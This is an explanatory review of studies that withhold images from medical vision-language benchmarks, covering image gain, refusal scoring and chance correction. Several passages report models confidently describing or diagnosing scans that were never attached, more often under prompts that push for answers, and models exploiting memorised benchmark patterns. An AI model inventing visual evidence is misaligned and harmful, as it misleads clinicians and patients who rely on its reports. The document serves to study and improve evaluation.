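# Withholding the Images from Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks: What the Change in Score Shows

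## What it means to withhold the image, and five ways to explain the result

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It usually consists of a language model, first trained on text alone, and an image encoder that converts a picture into a form the language model can process. General-purpose models accept chest X-rays as well as everyday photographs, and developers have also trained specialised versions, such as Google's MedGemma, on medical images. The usual test of how well these models read medical images is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly.

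Each question in a medical image benchmark comes with one or more images. Here is an invented item of a common kind:

> A 23-year-old man, tall, thin and a smoker, has had sharp pain on the right side of his chest and mild breathlessness since this morning. The pain began suddenly while he was watching television. Breath sounds are quieter on the right. His chest radiograph is shown. What is the most likely diagnosis?
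>
> A. Pneumonia
> B. Pulmonary embolism
> C. Primary spontaneous pneumothorax, small, without tension
> D. Pericarditis

The correct answer is C. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and on this patient's film a fine line marks the edge of the lung where it has come away from the wall. A doctor who read the short written history, called the vignette, but never saw the film would probably choose C too.

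Other benchmarks supply much less text. Some ask only whether a named finding is present, which gives a model little information beyond the finding's name. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) used a version of VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, that has 430 yes-or-no questions, nearly half of them of this sort. Picture quizzes such as the NEJM Image Challenge mostly ask "what is the diagnosis?" after a line or two of context. Exam questions with long vignettes are at the other end of the range, because a vignette can contain most of the case. MedXpertQA-MM has 2,000 five-option questions, of which 1,199 ask for a diagnosis, 448 ask for a treatment and the rest cover basic science.

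### The basic terms

Image ablation means running a benchmark again with the image removed or replaced and everything else unchanged. Full-input accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly with both text and image. Text-only accuracy is the share it answers correctly with the question and options but no image. The difference is the image gain:

image gain = full-input accuracy − text-only accuracy

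A model that scores 70% with the images and 60% without them has an image gain of 10 percentage points. The gain is negative when the images lower the score.

The chance level is the score expected from random choice among the options, which is 25% for the item above and 50% for a yes-or-no question. Text-only accuracy means little unless it is compared with chance. On *NeuroQA* (2026), a brain MRI benchmark whose developers balanced the answers to remove textual cues, text-only accuracy is 44.6%, only 5.1 points above chance for its mix of questions. The same developers found a text-only accuracy of 49.2% on MedBookVQA, a set from medical textbooks, which is not much higher but is 24.2 points above that benchmark's chance level.

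On yes-or-no questions, a model can also score well by always giving the more common answer. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on cases where the finding is present and the accuracy on cases where it is absent, so a constant answer scores 50%. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested a medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, that answered Yes to every question. It scored 59.7% accuracy on their questions about whether a finding was present, but 50.0% balanced accuracy.

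### Where the test comes from

Researchers first ran this kind of test on questions about everyday photographs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, showed that in a popular dataset "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and that answering "yes" without seeing the image scored 87% on questions that began "Do you see a". A network that received only the question scored 48.2%, compared with 54.4% for a similar network that also received the photograph. They then paired each question with two similar photographs that have different answers, and on the new data the two networks scored 43.0% and 51.6%. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) added test sets in which the common answers differ from those in the training data, so that relying on a habit learned from the questions no longer works. *Overcoming Language Priors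 in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) called the question-only model a "standard and powerful baseline". The problem returned on a larger scale with modern models, because they know so much before they see any picture. In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), Google's GeminiPro scored 42.9% without images on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions, where random choice scores 22.1%. The same paper introduced a metric called "multi-modal gain", which is much like the image gain.

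### What happens to the score

Models usually score lower on medical benchmarks when the images are withheld, but the drop is often smaller than one would expect from a test of image reading, and sometimes scores rise. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 configurations of open models on six sets of medical multiple-choice questions, including picture quizzes from the journals NEJM and JAMA. Average accuracy was 62.6% with everything supplied and 54.0% without the image. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks, three of them medical, and found that they kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. Neither group concludes that models never use images.

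Averages like these hide a wide spread between models. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro scored 77.8% with images and 37.9% without, according to the counts Asadi and colleagues report, an image gain of about 40 points. The gain was about 22 points for GPT-5.1 and about 17 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested five models on MedXpertQA-MM and found that the image added barely one point. The models, the prompts and the selection of questions may all have contributed to that disagreement, but MedXpertQA-MM clearly has no single image gain.

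In a second study, *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) took 60 questions from the Italian state exam for doctors, all of which they had judged to require the image, and replaced each image with a blank placeholder. GPT-4o lost 27.9 points, while three other models lost between 2.4 and 8.5. Felizzi and colleagues report that GPT-4o's score fell so far largely because it refused to answer without an image. Refusing is arguably the right response, but it reveals little about how well a model reads an image it is given. The larger drop is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o relies more on the images than the other models do, though Felizzi and colleagues lean toward that reading.

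The effect of withholding the image depends as much on the benchmark as on the model. In the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues compared, scores on DocVQA were 77 points higher with the image than without it. Its questions are about scanned documents, and the answer is usually printed on the page. The effect can also vary within a benchmark. In *SurgCheck* (2026), which uses surgical questions, withholding the image lowered a fine-tuned model's score only from 79.4 to 72.6 on questions about which action was under way, while questions about anatomy depended far more on the image.

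Scores sometimes rise when the image is withheld. In *PathoJev*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that their pathology model lost 6.7 to 35.5 points on seven of eight benchmarks without the image and gained 3.3 points on the eighth, which has 90 questions, so the gain amounts to three answers. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested MedGemma on a balanced set of 1,000 chest X-ray cases with accompanying clinical text. It scored 76% with text and image and 81% with text alone, a gain that is harder to attribute to chance.

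Ahmed and colleagues offer a way to separate the benchmark's part in all this from the model's. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Write H(A | Q) for the uncertainty about the answer that remains once one knows the question, and H(A | Q, V) for the uncertainty that remains once one has seen the image as well. The difference,

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

is the information that the image carries about the answer for an ideal reader, one who knows exactly how questions, images and answers go together in that benchmark. It depends on the benchmark alone. It can be close to zero but never below it, since an ideal reader can always disregard a picture that does not help. The image gain has no such floor. One measures it on a particular model, and Ahmed and colleagues are careful to add that their accuracy counts do not estimate the information quantity. So a negative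 image gain, if it is larger than sampling error, is never a fact about the questions alone. It takes a model that handles those images in a less than ideal way.

### Five explanations

Five explanations compete for a small or negative image gain. Variations on the invented item can illustrate each of them.

1. The wording gives the answer away, or the model has memorised the item. Option C is the longest of the four and the only one with qualifying detail, and a model could choose it for that reason with no knowledge of medicine. A cue like this is a shortcut: it predicts the benchmark's answer without the medical evidence the question is meant to test. Memorised items have the same effect. On MMMU a model called Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% without images and 44.8% with them, although the language model inside it had scored only 25.7% on the same text before its training on images. The likeliest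 reason is that some of the test questions were in the later training data.

2. The case history legitimately suffices. A tall young smoker with sudden one-sided chest pain and quiet breath sounds on that side probably has a pneumothorax, and a good clinician would say so before the film arrived. Felizzi and colleagues give a real example, a 73-year-old man with a rough, brown, clearly bordered skin lesion of 3 cm and several similar ones. GPT-4o correctly answered seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, without the photographs.

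3. The image misleads. A man has a pulmonary embolism after a long flight, and a fold of skin on his film looks so much like the edge of a collapsed lung that a careful radiologist could call it a pneumothorax. The misleading image in this sense is one whose appearance points even a competent reader towards a wrong answer. With the text alone, the flight and a swollen calf lead to the correct option.

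4. The model misreads a sound image, or any image disturbs it. The film shows the lung edge clearly, but the model takes the line for the border of a rib and answers pneumonia. In the other variant the content of the film is irrelevant, and the model reasons less well about the history whenever a picture of any kind accompanies it.

5. The answer key comes from text. The radiologist's report reads "no pneumothorax", the benchmark's key records the finding as absent, and a model that detects the thin rim of air on the film loses the point. Many chest X-ray benchmarks have such report-derived labels, meaning correct answers that software extracted from the written report and that nobody checked against the image. When the model also receives the report, it has the source of the key in front of it. Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *ModaLens*, gave MedGemma-27B the report alone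 and measured a balanced accuracy of 0.770; with the image added it was 0.717. They point out that such a fall measures movement away from the report's label and does not establish a visual error.

The line between a shortcut and a sufficient history is not always clear. Wang and colleagues argue that it has to be drawn for each question, according to what the question is supposed to test. A chest tube on the film may be what a question asks about. But if the question is whether the patient has a pneumothorax, the tube is a shortcut, because doctors insert one to treat the condition. The model's explanation of its answer is a poor guide to the difference. In the skin case, GPT-4o justified its answer with "comedo-like openings" and "pseudo-horn cysts", which Felizzi and colleagues list among the findings in the photographs, not among the details in the text.

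Wording cues and sufficient histories can reduce the image gain to about zero, but they don't explain why a model would do worse with the image than without it. Only misleading images, the model's handling of images, or the answer key can explain a clearly negative gain.

### Why one difference in accuracy cannot decide

Suppose a hospital's evaluators find that a model scores the same with and without the images. If cues in the wording let the model answer without the images, its full-input accuracy overstates the evidence that it can read films, and the evaluators should repair or drop those items. If misleading images are responsible instead, the items test a skill clinicians need, which is weighing a deceptive film against the rest of the case, and a model that falls for the skin fold has at least used the film. Dropping every question that models can answer without the image would then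 remove some of the most useful ones.

A question whose image misleads competent readers seems to be a bad question, unless the history in the vignette lets them correct the misreading. In that case, the question resembles ordinary clinical work.

Evaluators cannot tell from the image gain which situation they are in, because it is a net figure. An image gain of zero on 100 questions could mean that the model gave the same answers with and without the images, or that the images led it to get 15 more questions right and 15 others wrong. The figure also depends on what the model does without an image, as Lotfinia and colleagues note, so a change in accuracy does not show whether a correct answer given with the image was based on the evidence for the finding in question. A benchmark can also have several problems at once. A set of a thousand items can easily contain some with answer options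 that give away the correct choice, some with patient histories that reveal too much, and some with an incorrect answer key.

A small experiment on newborn jaundice produced a result with several possible explanations. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Open-Source Vision-Language Models on Diverse Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025), models had to classify infants from a photograph, from the level of bilirubin (the pigment that turns the skin yellow), or from both. Three of the models did better with the bilirubin value alone than with both. The paper suggests that the image may have interfered with clinical reasoning. But a threshold of 12.9 mg/dL separated the two groups of infants perfectly, so the bilirubin value was enough to classify every infant, and adding the photograph could only leave a correct answer unchanged or make it wrong. The photographs may have been misleading, since skin colour varies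 with the lighting. The models may have misinterpreted good photographs, or any picture at all might have interfered with their use of the bilirubin value. The three accuracy figures for each model are consistent with all of these explanations. Giving the models the same bilirubin value with a photograph of a different infant would help distinguish between them.

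## How to withhold the image and what to tell the model

In the jaundice experiment, the models received the bilirubin value with no photograph. This is one of at least five ways evaluators have withheld images, and none of them removes only the medical evidence.

| Method | What the model receives | What changes besides the medical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent removal | The text alone, in a prompt that still speaks of an image | The prompt is now false, and the input is shorter |
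| Announced removal | The text alone, with a note that the image is missing and a request for a best guess | The note and the request may affect how readily and how carefully the model answers |
| Blank image | The text and a uniform black, white or grey picture | The model has a picture to process, and may remark that it is empty |
| Noise | The text and a picture made of random pixels | The picture resembles nothing in clinical practice |
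| Unrelated photograph | The text and a clear picture of something else | The picture contradicts the question |

Removing the image shortens the prompt, because the language model receives the image as tokens, the same units in which it processes text. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, one radiograph added 66 tokens to the prompt of Qwen3-VL-32B and 578 to that of LLaVA-Med-7B. Replacing the image with a blank picture of the same size keeps the prompt the same length. Token counts are also useful for checking the full-input run, because an image that failed to upload leaves the prompt at its text-only length.

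Published labels do not reliably show how the image was withheld. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a study of how models react to rephrased chest X-ray questions, describes a "text-only mode" in which the models received a uniform grey picture. MedGemma-27B gave the same answer with the grey picture as with the real one on 85.0% of 2,499 questions, and MedGemma-4B did so on 66.4%. These figures could well be different with no picture at all.

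### Silent removal and descriptions of images that do not exist

Silent removal works only if the model answers without objecting. To find out how often models object, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that do not exist. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, licence plates and circuit diagrams. One question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent the questions with no image and no further instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image" to questions that also made sense without one.

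The researchers then used another model, GPT-5, to check whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A reply that did neither counted as a mirage, their term for an answer that describes an absent image without any sign of doubt. Because the check didn't cover descriptions, an unhedged one-line answer with no visual detail would also have counted.

Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average mirage rate above 60%, and some replies contained diagnoses for scans that nobody had attached. The rate rose to 90–100% for most models when the prompt included the common evaluation instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised it sharply. That line increased the rate even in the consumer chat interfaces, where the same models otherwise noticed a missing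 image more often.

The 60% figure may be somewhat too high. Ahmed and colleagues gave the same judging instructions to a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, and compared its verdicts with human labels on 420 replies. The judge caught 96% of the mirages, but only 48% of the replies it flagged were mirages according to the human labels. But the models that wrote the replies had received blank or wrong pictures, and some of the replies the judge flagged correctly described a wrong picture. That mistake is impossible on Phantom-0, so we can't tell from this comparison how large the error is there.

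Silent removal therefore covers a range of conditions, depending on how strongly the prompt pushes the model to answer, and standard benchmark prompts usually push hard. For MedXpertQA-MM, Asadi and colleagues instructed the models to answer "based on the provided medical image" and added, "You MUST select exactly one answer." Few models will object to a missing image after those instructions. Such a prompt suits an evaluator who wants high coverage, but it would be a poor test of whether the model notices a failed upload.

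### Why announcing the removal may lower the score

Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 under announced removal on three benchmarks: MedXpertQA-MM, the microscopy set MicroVQA, and MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. They added to the prompt, "However, the image has been removed for this question." They also asked the model to guess as well as it could, "based on your knowledge", and to explain its choice.

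GPT-5.1 answered 44–48% of the questions correctly on each of the three benchmarks when the images were removed silently, and its accuracy fell on all three when the removal was announced. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored higher under silent removal in 23, higher under announced removal in five, and the same in two. If each subject were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries, so the effect is probably real for this model.

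The researchers infer that the model has two modes. When asked to guess, it answers conservatively, relying on obvious clues in the text. When the prompt implies that an image is present, it behaves as though it had one and exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark. If they are right, benchmark designers who search for questions that need no image by telling the model the image has been removed will miss many of them.

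Simpler explanations also fit this result. The added text states that the image is gone, invites a guess, directs the model to its general knowledge, and asks for a written reason. The invitation to guess may make the model reason less carefully, and "based on your knowledge" may draw its attention away from the details of the vignette. The prompt also contradicts itself, because it still includes the original instruction to use the provided image. If telling the model that the image is gone produces more refusals, or more hedged answers that the scoring program cannot parse, accuracy will fall even though the model can use the text as well as before.

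There is good evidence that wording alone can make a model more or less cautious. Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B blank and wrong pictures and counted how often it answered as if the picture supported the question. The rate was 44.7% with the ordinary prompt and 89.9% with an instruction to answer directly. An instruction to abstain when the image did not support the question lowered the rate to 7.0%, but the model then also declined 38.0% of the questions that came with the correct image. These results concern willingness to answer, whereas GPT-5.1 was instructed to choose an option. They make caution a plausible explanation for its lower score but don't confirm it.

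An experiment could separate the accounts by adding the sentences one at a time. The most informative control would keep the image but still ask for a best guess. If accuracy fell there too, the wording would be at least partly responsible. If a bare statement that the image is missing produced the whole drop, the idea of two regimes would become more credible. Even then, the result would show only that the model treats the two prompts differently, not that it exploits hidden patterns when the image is removed without notice. Asadi and colleagues themselves describe their account of the mechanism as inferential.

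In practice, it is enough to know that telling a model the image has been removed can produce lower text-only accuracy than removing it silently, and so a larger image gain. Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, cite this finding as their reason for removing images silently from 286 specialist exam questions. Silent removal is sensible for studying how much the text gives away, since the higher score is closer to what the text allows, but their choice assumes that a result for GPT-5.1 holds for nine other models. Announced removal is arguably fairer for a comparison with doctors, because a doctor would know that the image was missing. Running both versions takes little extra work, and a large difference between them is a reason not to rely on either figure alone.

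The prompt should not name the benchmark. When Asadi and colleagues added "You are answering questions from the MicroVQA dataset", Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images rose on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. They suspect that the model had learned the structure of these benchmarks, and perhaps some of the questions, from its training data. Their main prompts also named the benchmark, which probably raised their text-only scores somewhat.

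The same researchers ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort with images and at medium effort without them, because at high effort it sometimes looped endlessly when the image was missing. They found no significant difference between the two effort levels on the datasets they checked, but anyone who changes another setting along with the image should still disclose it.

### Two possible mechanisms inside the model

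When a model answers correctly without an image, it may be relying on the wording alone, or it may be processing the question as though it had a picture. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that both happen. It calls the first "textual biases" and the second "spurious images", meaning internal representations of visual content that nobody supplied. Both could occur when the image is removed silently, so this distinction is separate from the one between silent and announced removal.

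They looked for traces in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. Their tool is a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a label from the numbers a model computes internally, known as its activations. What a probe can reveal depends entirely on the labels, and these came from a comparison of each model's replies with and without the image:

- A with-image reply was "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts).
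- It was "non-mirage-like" if the reply without the image complained that the image was missing or that the question was unanswerable without it. A text-matching rule found these complaints.
- The researchers set ambiguous cases aside.

Topic and phrasing could easily reveal such labels. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times, and they trained probes on pairs in which two versions of the same question, with the same image, had received different labels. On VQA-RAD, a simple probe reached 75% accuracy for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the text of the replies reached 62% and 59%. On MedXpertQA, the probe barely outperformed the text classifier for Ovis, with 68% accuracy compared with 67%.

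Another version of the probe used the difference between a model's activations with and without the image, and it reached 96–97% on VQA-RAD. This probe may just be detecting refusals, because the researchers extracted activations from whole conversations, including the replies, and a refusal in the no-image reply is what earns the "non-mirage-like" label.

The labels usefully record whether a model's answer stays the same when the image is withheld, but they cannot show that the model ignored the image when it had one. In the case of the tall young smoker with chest pain, the history already suggests a pneumothorax. A model that reads the film correctly and finds one will give the same answer with and without the film, probably in similar words, and its reply will count as mirage-like. A refusal to answer without the film also doesn't prove that the model reads films when it gets them.

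The evidence for two mechanisms comes from differences between benchmarks. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the mirage-like examples from VQA-RAD as having questions that need the image, compared with about half of those from MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that the VQA-RAD answers must come mostly from spurious images, and that a mixture of mechanisms makes the other benchmarks harder to probe. But accuracy did not improve when they trained separate probes on questions that seemed to need the image and questions that did not, which is some evidence against that explanation. VQA-RAD questions are also short and similar to one another, which alone might make them easier to classify. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their account a hypothesis and say that confirming it would require intervening on the activations.

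### Blank images, noise and a photograph of a cat

Lotfinia and colleagues compared several ways of withholding the image on the same 1,852 questions, all of the form "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?" Five vision-language models answered them with the radiograph, with no image, with one photograph of a cat, and with one fixed noise picture generated to match the average brightness and contrast of the radiographs. In every condition the prompt still referred to a chest X-ray.

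Gemma-4-26B declined every question when given no image. It declined 840 when shown the noise and 1,599 when shown the cat, nearly always with the words "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". It answered No to all the others.

Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B also answered No to every question when given noise or the cat. With no image, Qwen3-VL-32B answered Yes to 30.5% of the questions and MedGemma-1.5-4B to 8.1%. Deleting the image and replacing it with noise are therefore not interchangeable, even for a single model.

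The remaining two models' answers barely changed. Mistral-Small-4-119B repeated about 87% of its correct answers when shown noise or the cat, and 86% with no image. It had already answered No to most of the questions with the real radiographs. LLaVA-Med-7B answered Yes to every question, with or without the radiographs.

The switch to a constant No shows that accuracy may have little to do with reading text. No is the correct answer to 750 of the 1,852 questions, so a model that always says No scores 40.5%. If 80% of the findings in a set were absent, the same model would score 80%, and the radiographs would seem almost unnecessary. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that a constant No is also ambiguous, since the model may have detected no disease in the noise or may have detected that the picture was not a radiograph.

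An unsuitable picture can push a model toward one answer. The researchers also tested a conventional classifier that uses only the image and cannot decline to answer. It reported the finding in 76.6% of cases when given the noise and in 84.0% when given the cat.

Blank pictures have the same problem in a milder form. Felizzi and colleagues ran each model ten times on the Italian exam questions, with these average scores:

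| Model | Real images | Blank placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% |

With only 60 questions, the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini with the placeholder runs from 71.7% to 91.0%. The models also responded differently to the placeholder. On an endoscopy question, GPT-4o replied that it could not deduce anything from the image and gave no answer. On a chest X-ray question, GPT-5-mini wrote "NO IMAGE!" in its explanation but still described the position of the opacities and correctly identified them as ECG electrodes.

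Ahmed and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the picture supported the question more often when the image was black than when it was wrong. It did so on 73.9% of black images, 37.5% of wrong images from the same field and 23.7% of images from another field. Perhaps a wrong picture gives the model something to describe. Their judge did not count an accurate description of a wrong picture as a mirage.

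For most purposes, removing the image without telling the model is the better starting point. A blank image makes sense where the software requires an image or the input length must stay constant. Noise images and cat photos mainly test whether a model recognises an unsuitable image. Swapping in another patient's image is more informative than any of these, and a later section covers it.

### How to score refusals

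Refusing to answer without the image may be sensible, but it complicates an ablation because the scoring program has to classify the refusal somehow, and most programs count it as an error.

Suppose a model scores 70% on 100 four-option questions with images. Without the images, it refuses 40 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly. Counting refusals as errors gives a text-only accuracy of 36% and an image gain of 34 points. With the same replies, text-only accuracy is 60% if refusals are excluded and 46% if each refusal is credited with the 25% expected from a random choice. Had the model answered every question, its text-only accuracy could have been anywhere from 36% to 76%, and the image gain anywhere from 34 points to minus 6.

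In symbols, let *r* be the share of questions refused, *a* the accuracy on the questions answered, and *b* the accuracy the model would have had on the refused ones. Then

accuracy with refusals as errors = (1 − *r*) × *a*

accuracy had the model answered everything = (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *b*

Scoring refusals as errors assumes that *b* is zero, which is worse than chance, and overstates the image gain by *r* × *b*. This is why GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images in one test, described later. If GPT-4o had refused 30% of the questions in the Italian study (a hypothetical figure), its accuracy on the rest would be 79%, close to the other models' scores. Gemma-4-26B refused every question when the radiograph was missing, so counting refusals as errors would make its image gain equal to its full-input accuracy.

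Leaving refusals out also has a drawback, because models do not refuse at random. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine several views of one scene, includes a run without images. Three of the models never refused, but Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations and only 21 of 700 about counting. Its accuracy on the questions it answered would almost entirely reflect how well it guesses numbers. The full-input score used for comparison should therefore cover the same questions, and even then the result holds only for the kinds of question the model answered.

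The way refusals are scored can substantially change published figures. Lotfinia and colleagues tested a version of MedGemma-27B that received only text. On 696 questions about whether a sentence from a report matched the radiograph, it declined to answer 251 and asked for the image. Its accuracy was 46.1% excluding refusals and 29.5% counting them as errors.

Refusals also distort question-by-question results. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts Japanese licensing exam questions into four groups: correct with and without the images, correct only with them, correct only without them, and wrong both times. If a model answers a question correctly with the image but refuses to answer without it, scoring the refusal as an error counts the question as one the image helped to solve, even though the model might have known the answer from the text.

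The scoring program must first be able to recognise a refusal. Lotfinia and colleagues initially limited replies in the no-image condition to ten tokens. This cut off 2,103 of Gemma-4-26B's replies before the model had given an answer, so the team generated those again with a limit of 64. Their program searched for typical phrases such as "I need to see the image" and separated refusals from empty, truncated and unreadable replies. Programs that search for a Yes or a No can also mistake other text for an answer. With a terser version of the question, every answer that the program recorded for LLaVA-Med-7B came from "No." used as an abbreviation for "number", in sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number".

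Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded between 3.2% and 8.7% of replies, depending on the model, but this share combines refusals with hedged and off-topic answers. It is better to count refusals separately, with and without the image, and to publish one accuracy figure that treats refusals as errors and another that covers only the questions the model answered in both conditions. If refusals are common, the evaluator can ask the refused questions again and require a choice. Those answers should be reported separately, because a prompt that acknowledges the missing image and asks for a guess is announced removal.

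## How to score what is left: chance, constant answers and paired questions

Once the refusals are sorted out, an evaluator has two accuracies for each model, one with the images and one without. Asadi and colleagues divide one by the other and call the result the mirage score:

mirage score = text-only accuracy ÷ full-input accuracy × 100%

A model that scores 70% with the images and 56% without them has a mirage score of 80%, meaning that it keeps 80% of its accuracy without the images. Leading models had mirage scores of 70–80% when averaged over six benchmarks. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

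### Correcting the mirage score for chance

Lucky guesses inflate this ratio. If a model answers 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly with the images and 50% without them, its mirage score is 83%, which suggests that most of its correct answers came from the text. But random guessing would also score about 50%, so the model does no better than chance without the images.

Even a model that read images perfectly would have a mirage score of 50% on yes-or-no questions whose wording held no clue to the answer. If the questions had five options, the score would be 20%. Mirage scores from benchmarks with different numbers of options are therefore not comparable.

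Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies solves this:

chance-corrected score = (text-only accuracy − chance) ÷ (full-input accuracy − chance)

The model in the example now scores 0%. The formula assumes that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with probability *c* of guessing right. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, so *k* = (accuracy − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*). Dividing the *k* without images by the *k* with images gives the corrected score. Real models don't divide questions so neatly into known and guessed, so the result is a rough estimate of how much of its knowledge a model keeps without the images.

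Asadi and colleagues publish enough counts to work this out for three models on two medical benchmarks. They describe MicroVQA's 1,042 questions as having five options, which would put chance at 20%. But Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, who developed the benchmark, report a random baseline of 22.0% in *MicroVQA* (2025), so some questions probably have fewer than five options. The table uses 22% for MicroVQA and 20% for MedXpertQA-MM.

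| Benchmark and model | Text-only accuracy | Full-input accuracy | Image gain (points) | Mirage score | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 18 | 71% | 55% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 19 | 71% | 55% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 37 | 47% | 22% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 22 | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 17 | 75% | 64% |
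| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 40 | 49% | 31% |

The correction makes the most difference for Gemini-3-Pro. It answered 335 MicroVQA questions correctly without images, but guessing alone would have produced about 229. If chance were 20%, its corrected score would be 25%, so the uncertainty about the number of options matters little.

The same counts contradict one of the paper's main claims. Asadi and colleagues write that for every model and benchmark they tested, the accuracy without images exceeded the further accuracy gained from the images. That would put every mirage score above 50%, but Gemini-3-Pro's are 47% and 49%. They do not explain the discrepancy, though the counts come from their work on filtering benchmarks, which may have used different runs from those behind the claim. The claim is also easy to meet on a yes-or-no benchmark such as VQA-RAD, because a model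 that scores 50% by guessing can gain at most another 50 points.

The number of options may also partly explain why the medical benchmarks looked especially easy to answer without images. Asadi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of writing expert-level medical questions and to the role of statistics in medicine. But averaged over the three models in the table, the mirage score is 63% on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, and 64% on the non-medical MMMU-Pro. The third medical benchmark is VQA-RAD, where guessing gets about half the answers right.

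The corrected score is unstable when full-input accuracy is close to chance, because the divisor is then tiny. If a model scores 55% on yes-or-no questions with images, scoring 50% without them gives a corrected score of 0%, while scoring 54% gives 80%. On 400 questions, that four-point difference can easily be sampling error. It is safer to publish both accuracies, the chance level and the image gain, and to treat either ratio as a supplement.

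### Constant answers

Chance is the right baseline for a model that spreads its guesses evenly, but many models do not. In *LiteMedCoT-VL*, Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on PMC-VQA, whose test set has 2,000 four-option questions. Without images, InternVL2-2B and SmolVLM2-2.2B both scored 21.9%, below the chance level of 25%.

Both models scored 21.9%, exactly what they would have scored by always choosing A. The correct answer is A for 437 questions, B for 638, C for 610 and D for 315. Ma and colleagues say the models fell back on the most frequent answer position, but that was B, and always choosing it would have scored 31.9%. The prompt ended with "Example Output: A", which may have led the models to choose A. They also could not refuse to answer, because the researchers took whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability.

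A model's image gain depends partly on which letter it falls back on when the images are withheld. SmolVLM2-2.2B scored 41.5% with the images and 21.9% without them, a gain of 19.6 points and the largest of the five. Its gain would have been 9.6 points if it had fallen back on B, and about 26 if it had fallen back on D. Its ability to read images would have been the same in all three cases, although Ma and colleagues treat such drops in score as confirmation that the models rely on the images.

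Of the other three models, only Qwen3-VL-4B, which scored 36.5% without images, stands out from the 31.9% that comes from always choosing B. The other two scored 32.3% and 32.9%, which is within sampling error of 31.9%. Ma and colleagues suggest that all three models made some use of cues in the text, which seems reasonable if their scores are compared with the 25% chance level. The two lower-scoring models may have used the text, but their accuracy is not evidence of it because always choosing B would score about the same.

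If the options are shuffled so that each letter is correct equally often, a model that always picks the same letter scores at chance. Shuffling does not help when the model favours a particular answer wherever it appears. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of CT and MRI scans that includes 1,000 multiple-choice questions about disease. Each of these questions has the option "no pathology seen", which is correct for the 28.1% of scans that are normal. Without the images, medical models such as MedGemma-4B chose this option almost every time. They were right about nearly all the normal scans and wrong about nearly all the abnormal ones, and scored close to the chance level of 25% overall.

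GPT-5 and InternVL3.5-14B also scored near chance, but they spread their answers over all the options. Only the separate accuracies for normal and abnormal scans show the difference. Butsanets and colleagues take the near-chance scores as confirmation that the questions contain few textual cues. A model that gives the same answer to every question provides little evidence about the wording, so most of the support for that conclusion comes from the general-purpose models.

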